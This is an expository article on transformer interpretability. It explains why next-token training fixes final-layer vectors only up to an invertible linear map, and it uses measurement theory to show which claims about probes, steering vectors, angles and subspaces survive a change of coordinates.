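# Which interpretability claims depend on an arbitrary choice of basis or metric

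## What does next-token training leave undetermined about a model's vectors?

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Most large models today are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces as the standard architecture for language modeling. Each layer of a transformer computes new lists of numbers from the previous layer's lists, and the model compares the last list with its vocabulary to get the probabilities.

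Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in a model's vectors represent, and much of it is geometry. A researcher might look for the direction that separates masculine from feminine words, measure the angle between that direction and the one that separates English from French, or ask what the 417th number in a vector encodes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) point out that "linear representation" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the differences between "woman" and "man" and between "queen" and "king" lie along one line, that a simple linear function can measure a concept, or that adding a vector can change a concept in the output.

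Next-token training does not directly reward any particular geometry in a model's vectors. It adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text, and many different sets of vectors give the same probabilities. For the last layer, under a mild condition, the probabilities determine the vectors up to an invertible linear map and a shift shared by all tokens.

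### From vectors to probabilities

A vector is a list of d numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, d is 768. Vectors are independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Any d independent vectors form a basis, which means that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates in that basis. A different basis gives the same arrow different coordinates. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region through the origin. Vectors span a subspace if their weighted sums fill it.

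None of this involves lengths or angles, which require an inner product. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into one number. The most familiar is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so (2,1)·(3,4) = 6 + 4 = 10. There are many others, such as one that counts the first coordinate ten times as heavily. Given an inner product, the length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and 0 for vectors at right angles, which are called orthogonal.

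The model's last step uses two kinds of vector. The context vector f(x) is what the network computes from the text so far, x. The token vector g(y) is a stored vector, one for each token y in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is why people often write p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)), with ∝ for "is proportional to". Dividing one token's probability by another's removes the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

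log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)).

This quantity is the log-odds of y₁ against y₂. The full set of log-odds determines every probability, so the output depends on the token vectors only through their differences.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that a wide range of systems fit this formula, including GPT-2, GPT-3, the text model BERT and ordinary image classifiers. Some models also add a fixed number, called an output bias, to each token's score. These models still fit the formula if we append a constant 1 to the context vector and the bias to the token vector. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) writes out this reduction for GPT-J, another transformer.

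### A change of vectors that leaves every output alone

Take any invertible d × d matrix A, meaning a linear map that some other matrix A⁻¹ undoes, and any fixed vector b. Replace the model's vectors as follows:

g′(y) = Ag(y) + b,  f′(x) = A⁻ᵀf(x).

Here ᵀ is the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The one fact needed about transposes is that a matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if one transposes it: (Mp)·q = p·(Mᵀq). The new score is then

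f′(x)·g′(y) = (A⁻ᵀf(x))·(Ag(y) + b)

= (A⁻ᵀf(x))·(Ag(y)) + (A⁻ᵀf(x))·b

= f(x)·(A⁻¹Ag(y)) + c(x)

= f(x)·g(y) + c(x).

In the third line, A⁻ᵀ moves across the dot product and becomes A⁻¹, which cancels A. The leftover term c(x) = (A⁻ᵀf(x))·b depends on the context but is the same for every token. In the softmax formula, it multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by exp(c(x)). This factor cancels, so p′(y|x) = p(y|x) for every token in every context.

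This transformation therefore preserves the model's outputs. Park and colleagues point out that it also leaves the value of the training objective unchanged, because the objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities. This doesn't settle whether the optimiser or the architecture favours some choices of A. The objective itself leaves a lot of freedom, since for the smallest GPT-2, A has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, and almost any values for them give an invertible matrix.

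If a model has an output bias, training also leaves the origin of its context vectors undetermined. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) notes that you can add a fixed vector t to every context vector and subtract t·g(y) from the bias of each token y without changing any score.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a toy model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, the English "king" and "queen" and the French "roi" and "reine". Going from the male word to the female one adds u = (1,0) to the token vector, and going from English to French adds v = (0,1). The vector for "king" is (0,0), and the vector for the current context is f = (2,1).

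The log-odds of female against male are f·u = 2, so the female word is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the male one. The log-odds of French against English are f·v = 1, so the French word is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the English one.

The matrix A, with rows (1,1) and (0,1), leaves u at (1,0) and moves v to (1,1). The matching matrix for context vectors is A⁻ᵀ, which has rows (1,0) and (−1,1) and moves f to (2,−1).

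| Token | Old vector | New vector | Score, old and new | Probability, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0.03 |
| queen | (1,0) | (1,0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| roi | (0,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| reine | (1,1) | (2,1) | 3 | 0.64 |

The log-odds are still (2,−1)·(1,0) = 2 for gender and (2,−1)·(1,1) = 2 − 1 = 1 for language. Adding the same vector to every token vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding b = (1,3) to all four new token vectors lowers every score by 1, since (2,−1)·(1,3) = −1.

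The geometry does change. The old directions for gender and language were orthogonal, with a cosine of 0. The new ones have dot product 1 and lengths 1 and √2, so their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The language direction is also longer than before by a factor of √2. The second coordinate of the context vector used to equal the log-odds of French against English. It has changed from 1 to −1, although those log-odds are unchanged.

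The dot product of a context vector with a difference of token vectors stayed the same. The softmax formula uses only products of this kind. It never takes the dot product of two token vectors, which the cosine of u and v requires.

### The converse: linear identifiability

The calculation so far leaves open whether other changes to the vectors, such as bending the space, would also preserve the outputs. Lee and Kondor pose this question as a thought experiment about two language models that produce identical outputs on all inputs but may differ in architecture, starting point and every learned weight. They ask what the two models' internal vectors must have in common.

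Statisticians call this a question of identifiability: how much of a model can one recover from the distribution it produces? For the weights of a neural network the answer is discouraging. As Roeder and colleagues note, one can swap two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, and get different weights for the same function. They therefore asked about the functions f and g instead of the weights behind them, and proved that two models of the softmax form with equal distributions have linearly related vectors. Their version used a separate matrix for each kind of vector and put a condition on both models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give a tighter one, in which the two matrices determine each other and only one model has to meet the condition. In the notation used here it reads:

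Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and dimension d, and one of them satisfies the diversity condition. Then one model gives every token the same probability as the other does, in every context, if and only if there is an invertible matrix A and a vector b such that f′(x) = A⁻ᵀf(x) and g′(y) = Ag(y) + b for all contexts x and tokens y.

The diversity condition requires that a model's context vectors span all d dimensions, and that the differences between its token vectors do too. The differences can span d dimensions only if there are at least d + 1 tokens, because one token serves as the reference point for the others. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider this easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and a dimension at most in the thousands. The count only shows that the condition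 can hold, since 50,000 vectors could all lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised token vectors satisfy the condition with probability one. One can check a particular trained model by computing the rank of its context vectors and of its token-vector differences.

The proof is short, and it shows where A and b come from. Fix a reference token y₀. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every context x and token y

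f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

By diversity there are d tokens whose differences from y₀ are independent. Write those differences side by side as the columns of a square matrix L, and write the second model's differences for the same tokens as the columns of L′. The d equations become one:

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

Since L has independent columns it is invertible, and f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x). The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ contains only token vectors, so it is the same for every context. Call it Aᵀ. Then A = L′L⁻¹, which is just the matrix that takes the first model's token differences to the second's. (In the example L is the identity matrix, with columns u and v, and L′ is A itself.)

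We still need to show that A is invertible and relate the two models' token vectors. Diversity again lets us choose d contexts whose vectors in the first model are independent. Aᵀ produces these vectors from the second model's vectors for the same contexts, which is possible only if A is invertible. So f′(x) = A⁻ᵀf(x). To relate the token vectors, we keep the same d contexts and let the token vary. This time we don't divide by a second token's probability, so the softmax denominators don't cancel. They add a constant for each context, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' denominators, which does not depend on the token. Solving the d equations gives g′(y) = Ag(y) + b, where b comes from those constants. Nielsen and colleagues also check that a different reference token, or a different set of d tokens, leads to the same A.

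Roeder and colleagues tested the result on trained networks. They first trained two networks from different random starting points in a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional vectors, designed to meet the theorem's conditions. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned one network's vectors with the other's, apart from a remaining mismatch that they attributed to imperfect optimisation. They then ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear maps could match the models' vectors at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The match was much closer at the last layer. This is encouraging, but it is a looser test than the simulation because the four models have different dimensions and do not produce the same probabilities, so the theorem makes no exact prediction about them.

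### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires equal dimensions and a shared vocabulary, but f and g may come from networks of any depth and design. If the diversity condition does not hold, the parts of the vectors that never affect a score can change in other ways, some of them nonlinear.

Two other limits matter more in practice. First, the theorem covers only the vectors whose inner products enter the softmax. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that earlier results for GPT-type models also cover only these vectors. Their own result for intermediate layers is approximate and needs a further condition on the network. Second, the theorem requires exactly equal distributions, which separately trained models almost never have. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that a small mismatch between distributions,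 by the usual measure, does not guarantee that the vectors are even close to linearly related.

These limits apply only to the converse. The first half, that A and b can change the final vectors without changing any output, doesn't require diversity, a second model or approximation. Anyone with a trained model of this form can pick a matrix and rewrite the vectors.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that maps of this kind preserve properties such as whether points lie on one line and how many dimensions a subspace has, but not lengths or angles. They argue that a claim about a model's vectors is incomplete until it specifies which changes count as mere redescription. Suppose someone reports that the toy model's second coordinate encodes language, that the direction for French is (0,1), and that gender and language are orthogonal.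 All three statements are true of the first set of vectors and false of the second, so it is unclear whether they are findings about the model or only about the set of vectors that training happened to produce.

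## What makes a claim about representations meaningful, and does the test apply to one fixed model?

Measurement theory, which studies how numbers represent quantities such as weight and temperature, has a test for statements like these. Suppose the maximum temperature was 10 degrees Celsius yesterday and is 20 today. The second number is twice the first, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68, a ratio of 1.36. Whether today is "twice as hot" as yesterday therefore depends on the scale.

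Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the transformations that leave them fit for their purpose. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, allows replacing each number x with ax + b, where a is positive. A ratio scale, such as weight, allows only multiplication by a constant, such as converting pounds to kilograms. For Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if it is invariant under that scale's transformations. The item at the median of a list stays at the median under any order-preserving change, but the item at the mean is guaranteed to stay at the mean only under x → ax + b.

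Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a definition for whole statements. A numerical statement is meaningful if no admissible change of scale alters whether it is true. Their example is three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit. The rise from the first day to the second is 0.95 times the rise from the second to the third, and this ratio is the same in Celsius. Statements about ratios of temperature differences are therefore meaningful, unlike statements about ratios of temperatures, which change with the scale.

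"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and a false statement can be meaningful. The definition also doesn't ban any operation outright. Suppes and Zinnes point out that "January was warmer on average than February" is meaningful, even though averaging involves adding temperatures, but "The temperatures of these two days add up to more than that of a third" is not. They allow that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. Louis Narens later wrote a book on the subject, *Theories of Meaningfulness* (2002).

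Applying the definition requires knowing which transformations are admissible, and Suppes and Zinnes require a uniqueness theorem to establish this. For a model's final layer, linear identifiability is such a theorem. It is the counterpart of "unique up to ax + b" for temperature, with the matrix A in place of the unit. A claim about vectors is then meaningful relative to a set of transformations if none of them changes whether the claim is true. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separately applies Stevens's classification to measurements of AI systems.

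### The four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues propose a scheme with four parts: a set of transformations, the object the claim is about, the procedure that produces the object, and the predicate, which is what the claim asserts about the object. The transformations must form a group, meaning that the set includes the transformation that changes nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in a row.

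One example is the claim that the gender direction in the token vectors lies along the line from *king* to *queen*. The object is a displacement, and the procedure computes it by subtracting the average vector of masculine words from the average vector of feminine words. Under g → Ag + b, each average becomes A times the old average plus b. The two b's cancel in the subtraction, so the new difference is A times the old one. The procedure therefore gives the same displacement in new coordinates, a property called equivariance. The predicate is "lies along the line from *king* to *queen*". If one displacement is a multiple of another, it is still a multiple after A acts on both, so the predicate is invariant and the whole claim passes for every A and b.

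This may no longer hold if the researcher uses a different procedure, such as taking the leading principal component, which is the direction along which the word vectors vary most. Finding that direction means comparing variances in different directions, which requires an inner product. If A stretches one coordinate tenfold, a different direction may have the largest variance. Changing the predicate can also cause a problem. "Is orthogonal to the language direction" fails for some A even if the procedure is the harmless difference of averages.

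Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by three groups, each contained in the one before. Write a change of coordinates as h → Mh + t, where h is any of the model's vectors, M is an invertible matrix and t a fixed shift. (At the final layer M is A for token vectors and A⁻ᵀ for context vectors.)

| Group | Allowed M | What it preserves | Quantities in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | any invertible matrix | straight lines, dimensions of subspaces and how they intersect | span, exact rank |
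| Similarity | a rotation or reflection times a positive number | also angles and ratios of lengths | cosine between two directions, leading principal subspace |
| Isometry | a rotation or reflection only | also lengths and distances | norm, size of a steering intervention |

The matrix in the king-and-queen example is affine but not a similarity, which is why it could change the angle between gender and language.

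Every claim passes this test if the only transformation allowed is the identity, which changes nothing. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a claim by the largest group of transformations under which it still holds. A claim about what the model computes must hold under at least the coordinate changes that the architecture can absorb without altering any output. Those changes depend on where in the network the researcher takes the vectors.

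An analysis with several steps needs checking as a whole. A researcher might estimate a direction as a difference of averages (valid under affine maps), compare it with another by cosine (valid only under similarities) and then scale it to a standard length (valid only under isometries). In general, the final conclusion then holds only under isometries. Yao and colleagues find this problem in SVCCA, a method for comparing the representations of two networks. Its second stage is invariant under all affine maps, but its first stage discards the directions with the least variance. Which directions those are depends on the metric, and the second stage cannot remove that dependence.

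### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A linear probe is a vector w fitted so that the score w·f(x) predicts some property of the text. A steering vector is a vector v added to f(x) to change the model's output. Both are lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change.

The output-preserving transformation maps f to A⁻ᵀf. It maps the steered vector f + v to A⁻ᵀf + A⁻ᵀv, so the steering vector must become A⁻ᵀv. The probe w must become Aw to keep its score the same, and a difference of token vectors transforms in the same way.

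Units of length give a rough analogy. If we measure in centimetres instead of metres, a displacement of 2 metres becomes 200 centimetres, while a gradient of 3 degrees per metre becomes 0.03 degrees per centimetre. A steering vector changes like the displacement, and a probe changes like the gradient.

The toy model shows what happens if one ignores the difference. The token-vector difference u = (1,0) is a probe on context vectors, since f·u is the log-odds of female against male. Suppose a researcher steers by adding this probe to the context vector f = (2,1). This gives (3,1), which raises the gender log-odds from 2 to 3 and leaves the language log-odds at 1. In the transformed coordinates, the probe is still (1,0) but the context vector is (2,−1), so adding them gives (3,−1). The gender log-odds are again 3, but the language log-odds are now (3,−1)·(1,1) = 2. Adding the gender probe therefore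 makes the output more French in one coordinate system but not in the other. If we instead transform the original intervention correctly, as a displacement, it becomes A⁻ᵀ(1,0) = (1,−1), and the language log-odds stay at 1.

Could some cleverer recipe turn probes into steering vectors without depending on the coordinates? No linear one can. Suppose T is a linear map that takes each probe to a steering vector and is the same in all coordinate systems. Changing coordinates and then applying T must give the same result as applying T and then changing coordinates, so for every A and w

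T(Aw) = A⁻ᵀT(w).

If A = cI, the map that multiplies every vector by c, then A⁻ᵀ divides by c, and since T is linear the equation becomes cT(w) = T(w)/c. With c = 2, this gives 2T(w) = T(w)/2, so T(w) must be zero for every probe w. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions the same conclusion holds without assuming that T is linear.

Choosing an inner product matches each probe with one displacement, the unique vector whose inner product with f equals the probe's score for every f. Under the ordinary dot product, that vector has the same coordinates as the probe, so copying the probe's array to use as a displacement seems harmless. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this practice a "type mismatch" that is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean.

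Comparing a probe w with a steering vector v by cosine presupposes a metric for the same reason. The product w·v is the same in any coordinates, since it is the amount by which steering with v raises the probe's score. The cosine divides this product by the lengths of w and v, which change with the coordinates. In the toy model, the gender probe and the steering vector start out identical, with a cosine of 1. In the new coordinates they are (1,0) and (1,−1), with a cosine of 0.71.

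In real models, a probe's weights and its activation pattern point in different directions in the coordinates that researchers use. The activation pattern is the probe's weights multiplied by the covariance matrix of the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes in two models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99. This close match makes sense, because multiplying by the covariance matrix turns a vector that transforms like a probe into one that transforms like a displacement. The exact cosines depend on the coordinates.

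*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests more directly whether a model uses a direction. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions, from a probe that corrects for the spread within each class to the difference of class averages, and compared their steering effects at an equal level of disturbance on neutral text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of averages than the best directions for probing. They also transferred directions from one model to another, using the linear map fitted from the first model to the second for steering vectors, and the transpose of the map fitted from the second to the first for probes. The transferred probes reached 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of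 the second model's own probes.

### The objection from the model one actually has

A researcher who has downloaded a model may find all this beside the point. The argument goes like this:

1. The researcher studies one trained model, and its weights are fixed.
2. The weights and the input determine every vector in the model, so they also determine every dot product and angle.
3. The cosine between two directions is therefore a definite number that anyone with the weights can recompute.
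4. The transformed model is hypothetical. Nobody trained it and nobody uses it.
5. What the cosine would be in that other model has no bearing on what it is in this one.

This argument is correct about the weights, and Yao and colleagues accept it. But premises 1 to 5 don't support the researcher's further claim that the model represents gender and language independently, which seems to be about what the model has learned or how it works. Lee and Kondor make the same point about probes. Fixing a checkpoint (one saved set of weights) does not make its coordinates intrinsic to the information it represents, since one can change the coordinates and the probe together and get the same score for every input.

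Suppes and Zinnes addressed a similar objection. If we specify Fahrenheit, "today's temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's" becomes true or false, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. They add that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish Fahrenheit from Celsius, which is absurd.

The comparison with temperature is weaker than it looks, which helps the objector. People chose the Fahrenheit scale, but the weights came from training, which may favor some coordinates over others. It is reasonable to test for this by experiment, because one can train the model again. So it matters a lot which of four things the claim is about.

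A claim about one model's particular weights needs a calculation as evidence. Such claims can be useful because someone who wants to steer or compress that model works with its actual coordinates and may not care whether another model shares them.

A claim about **the function the model computes** must be invariant, because two sets of weights that compute the same function cannot differ in a property of that function. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a common way of counting how many principal components of a data set are more than noise. The method shuffles each coordinate separately and keeps the components that stand out against the shuffled data. Karasan applied rotations that the neighbouring weights could compensate for. The components' variances stayed exactly the same, but the number of components kept changed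 in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, because the shuffling depends on the coordinates. One such failure refutes a claim about the function, but passing the test does not establish invariance, which requires a proof for the whole group of function-preserving transformations. For example, a cosine would pass Karasan's test, which used only rotations, but fail under the larger group at the final layer.

**Models trained this way.** A claim about such models need not be invariant, but a single model is only one example. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify generalising from an individual model to a population. Trott examined nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models, looking for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend to the preceding token. These heads consistently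 appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied much more between runs. A reported angle also needs to be checked across training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features of sparse autoencoders recur with a new random seed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stress that success with one model does not establish that a claim holds for models trained on different data or with a different architecture.

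A claim that a pattern reflects the structure of language, or of the world it describes, needs the most evidence. The pattern should recur in models that differ in architecture, data and training objective. It should be absent for arbitrary lists of words, because a pattern that appears there too may come from the method. Whether models agree also depends on the chosen group of transformations. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of this hypothesis disagree partly because they use criteria of different strength, such as whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours or on all distances. If the group allows too many transformations, agreement becomes trivial. For example, if the vectors have at least as many coordinates as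 there are inputs, and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent in each model, an invertible linear map can match any two models of equal dimension perfectly on those inputs.

### One sentence, read three ways

Suppose someone says of the toy model with its original vectors, u = (1,0) for gender and v = (0,1) for language, "In this model, the gender direction is orthogonal to the language direction."

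As a claim about these weights, the sentence is true because u·v = 0, though it is false for the transformed weights. The researcher can publish it as a measurement of this model without concluding anything from it about what the model computes.

A claim about representations can also be true relative to a chosen metric. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) shows that changing the coordinates while keeping the dot product is equivalent to keeping the coordinates and changing the inner product, because (Dp)·(Dq) = p·(DᵀDq) for any matrix D and vectors p and q. Cain changed the coordinates of the hidden vectors in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and compensated in the next layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average.

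We can preserve the angle by transforming the metric along with the vectors. In the toy model's new coordinates, the original dot product becomes p·(Gq), where G = A⁻ᵀA⁻¹ has rows (1,−1) and (−1,2). The new directions are (1,0) and (1,1), and G(1,1) = (0,1), so their inner product is (1,0)·(0,1) = 0 and they are orthogonal again. But the researcher now has to justify this metric, since someone who started in the new coordinates could have used the ordinary dot product there and reported 45 degrees.

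Sometimes there is a good reason to choose one metric over another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether the similarity of two truthfulness probes predicts how well a probe fitted in one domain works in another. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56 percent of the variation in performance, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98 percent. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it depends on the choice of test data but not on the coordinates.

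The sentence is not invariant, but it can be weakened to one that is: neither direction is a multiple of the other. It follows that some steering vector raises the log-odds of female against male by 1 and leaves the log-odds of French against English unchanged. The vector (1,0) does this in the original coordinates, and (1,−1) does in the new ones. If "the model represents gender and language independently" means only that the two can vary separately in the output, the weaker sentence is enough to support it without measuring an angle.

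## Which claims about probes and subspaces survive?

The weakened claim about gender and language is one of many that hold in every coordinate system the outputs allow. Most of them follow in a line or two from the rule g → Ag + b, f → A⁻ᵀf. This guarantee has conditions, and some common analysis steps remove it.

### Probes, subspaces and steering vectors

A linear probe scores a text by w·f(x) + c, where c is a constant. For the new vectors, replacing w with Aw keeps every score the same. This step is reversible, so linear probes on the old and new vectors can produce exactly the same scores, and their best possible accuracy is the same on any collection of texts. A claim such as "a linear probe can read sentiment with 90 percent accuracy" therefore survives. The claim "the probe puts most of its weight on coordinate 417" does not survive, because the weights change.

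An invertible matrix takes independent vectors to independent vectors, so a three-dimensional subspace stays three-dimensional. If one subspace contains another, it still does after the transformation. The dimension of the intersection of two subspaces also stays the same, because a vector lies in both subspaces exactly when its image lies in both images. Yao and colleagues mention that some language models represent days and months in circles. An invertible matrix takes the plane containing such a circle to another plane and preserves the order of the days around the circle, but it may turn the circle into an ellipse.

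The exact rank of a set of vectors is the dimension of their span, which is invariant. But small variations usually give real activations full rank, so researchers tend to count only the directions whose variance exceeds some threshold. That count can change when coordinates are rescaled. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and we count those with at least one percent of the total. The count is one, but multiplying the second coordinate by 100 makes the variances equal and the count two. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, a rank with a relative threshold is invariant only under similarities, and a rank with an absolute threshold is invariant only under isometries.

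Adding a steering vector v to f(x) changes the log-odds of y₁ against y₂ by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) in every context. This change is the same in any coordinates, because the token difference g(y₁) − g(y₂) transforms like a probe. Under the diversity condition, the changes for all pairs of tokens determine v, because the token differences span the whole space and only the zero vector has dot product zero with all of them. But an instruction such as "steer with a vector of length 5" means different things in different coordinate systems.

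### Parallel differences and proportional odds

People often report that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". A change of coordinates preserves this, along with the ratio β between the two steps. Marconato and colleagues prove what such a claim amounts to in terms of outputs. For a model that satisfies the diversity condition, and any β other than zero,

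g(y₁) − g(y₀) = β(g(y₃) − g(y₂))

holds if and only if, for every context x,

log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x)] = β log [p(y₃|x) / p(y₂|x)].

Taking the dot product of both sides of the first equation with f(x) gives the second. For the converse, let u and v be the two differences. Proportional log-odds mean that f(x)·(u − βv) = 0 for every context, and since the context vectors span the space, u − βv must be zero. In the toy model, β = 1, so the odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "reine" against "roi".

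One can therefore test for parallelism using only the probabilities. The condition is strict, since the log-odds must be proportional even in contexts where none of the four words makes sense. Trained models are unlikely to meet it exactly, so researchers usually report that the cosine of two differences is close to 1. This approximate version is not invariant. For example, the vectors (1,0) and (1,0.1) have a cosine of 0.995, but stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 100 turns them into (1,0) and (1,10), which have a cosine of 0.10. It is safer to measure near-parallelism by how close the two log-odds are to proportional over a stated set of contexts.

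The equivalence also doesn't depend on meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between pairs of random strings could be parallel too. Any link to meaning has to come from the choice of words and the regularities of human text.

They extend the analysis to what they call relational linearity. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a query q, such as "What is the written language?" The model represents q linearly if one matrix R and one vector r give the context vector of the combined text from that of s alone:

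f(s followed by q) = R f(s) + r, for every s.

Their definition requires this only on a chosen subspace, the one relevant to the possible answers. When it holds, a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the relative probabilities the model would assign to those answers if someone appended the question. Unlike this probe, the usual kind is fitted to human labels.

Under the diversity condition it is easy to see that this property doesn't depend on coordinates. Substituting f(s) = Aᵀf′(s) gives

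f′(s followed by q) = (A⁻ᵀRAᵀ) f′(s) + A⁻ᵀr,

which has the same form with a different matrix and vector. So if one model has the property, every model with the same outputs and dimension has it, and if one lacks it, they all do. The title *All or None* refers to this. The result doesn't establish that trained models have the property, which is an empirical matter.

### When the vectors do not fill the space

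Marconato and colleagues also work out what happens without the diversity condition. In one of their examples, three tokens have the vectors (1,0), (1,1) and (1,−1). These differ only in their second coordinate, so the first coordinate of a context vector adds the same amount to all three scores. We can therefore replace that first coordinate with any number without changing the probabilities.

Suppose four contexts have the vectors (0,0), (1,1), (2,0) and (3,1), and the output probabilities depend only on the second coordinate. The step from the first vector to the second is (1,1), and so is the step from the third to the fourth. If we change the fourth vector to (7,1), every probability stays the same, but the second step becomes (5,1) and the two steps are no longer parallel. No linear map takes the old vectors to the new ones. A probe that reads the first coordinate isn't guaranteed to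 work on another model with the same outputs either, since that model could have scrambled the coordinate.

Marconato and colleagues' general theorem covers all such cases, including models of different dimensions. A direction in the space of context vectors has no effect on the probabilities if its dot product with every token difference is zero. Likewise, a combination of token differences has no effect if its dot product with every context vector is zero. They project both kinds of vector onto subspaces that leave these parts out, and prove that two models give the same probabilities if and only if invertible linear maps relate what remains and preserve the dot products between the two kinds. They call this extended linear equivalence. The dimension of what remains is the model's effective complexity, and any two models with the same outputs share it, even if one has 768 dimensions and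 the other 1,024. It equals the rank of the table of log-odds against a reference token, with a row for each context and a column for each token.

The "all or none" results then hold inside these subspaces. If two token differences have parallel components there in one model, they do in every equivalent model, but the full vectors may not be parallel. Relational linearity carries over to equivalent models if the subspaces it involves lie within the effective ones.

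In practice, plots of leading principal components often show parallel differences clearly. Marconato and colleagues find this surprising, because large distortions in directions that have no effect would dominate the variance and hide this pattern. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that something in the training algorithm or architecture keeps the distortions small.

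### Models with nearly the same outputs

All of this assumes identical outputs. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) found that whether nearly identical outputs are enough depends on how one measures the difference. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability, weighted by one model's probabilities, so unlikely tokens hardly count. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ and another model swaps them. The log-odds between the tokens change from 6.9 to −6.9, but this adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. The theorem recovers the vectors from log-odds, which can differ greatly even when the divergence is small.

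The construction uses this gap. In the first model, all token vectors have the same length ρ but point in different directions, and each context vector is closest in angle to the vector of its most likely token. The second model permutes the token vectors. Each context vector moves with its most likely token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's vector. This changes which clusters of context vectors are neighbours, and for a suitable permutation no linear map matches the two sets of context vectors. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on the same token, so the divergence between the models approaches zero.

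In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors, never rose above 0.001. A corollary is that two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on data with one label per input and still have very different vectors. This doesn't apply directly to language models because text usually allows several continuations, although Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

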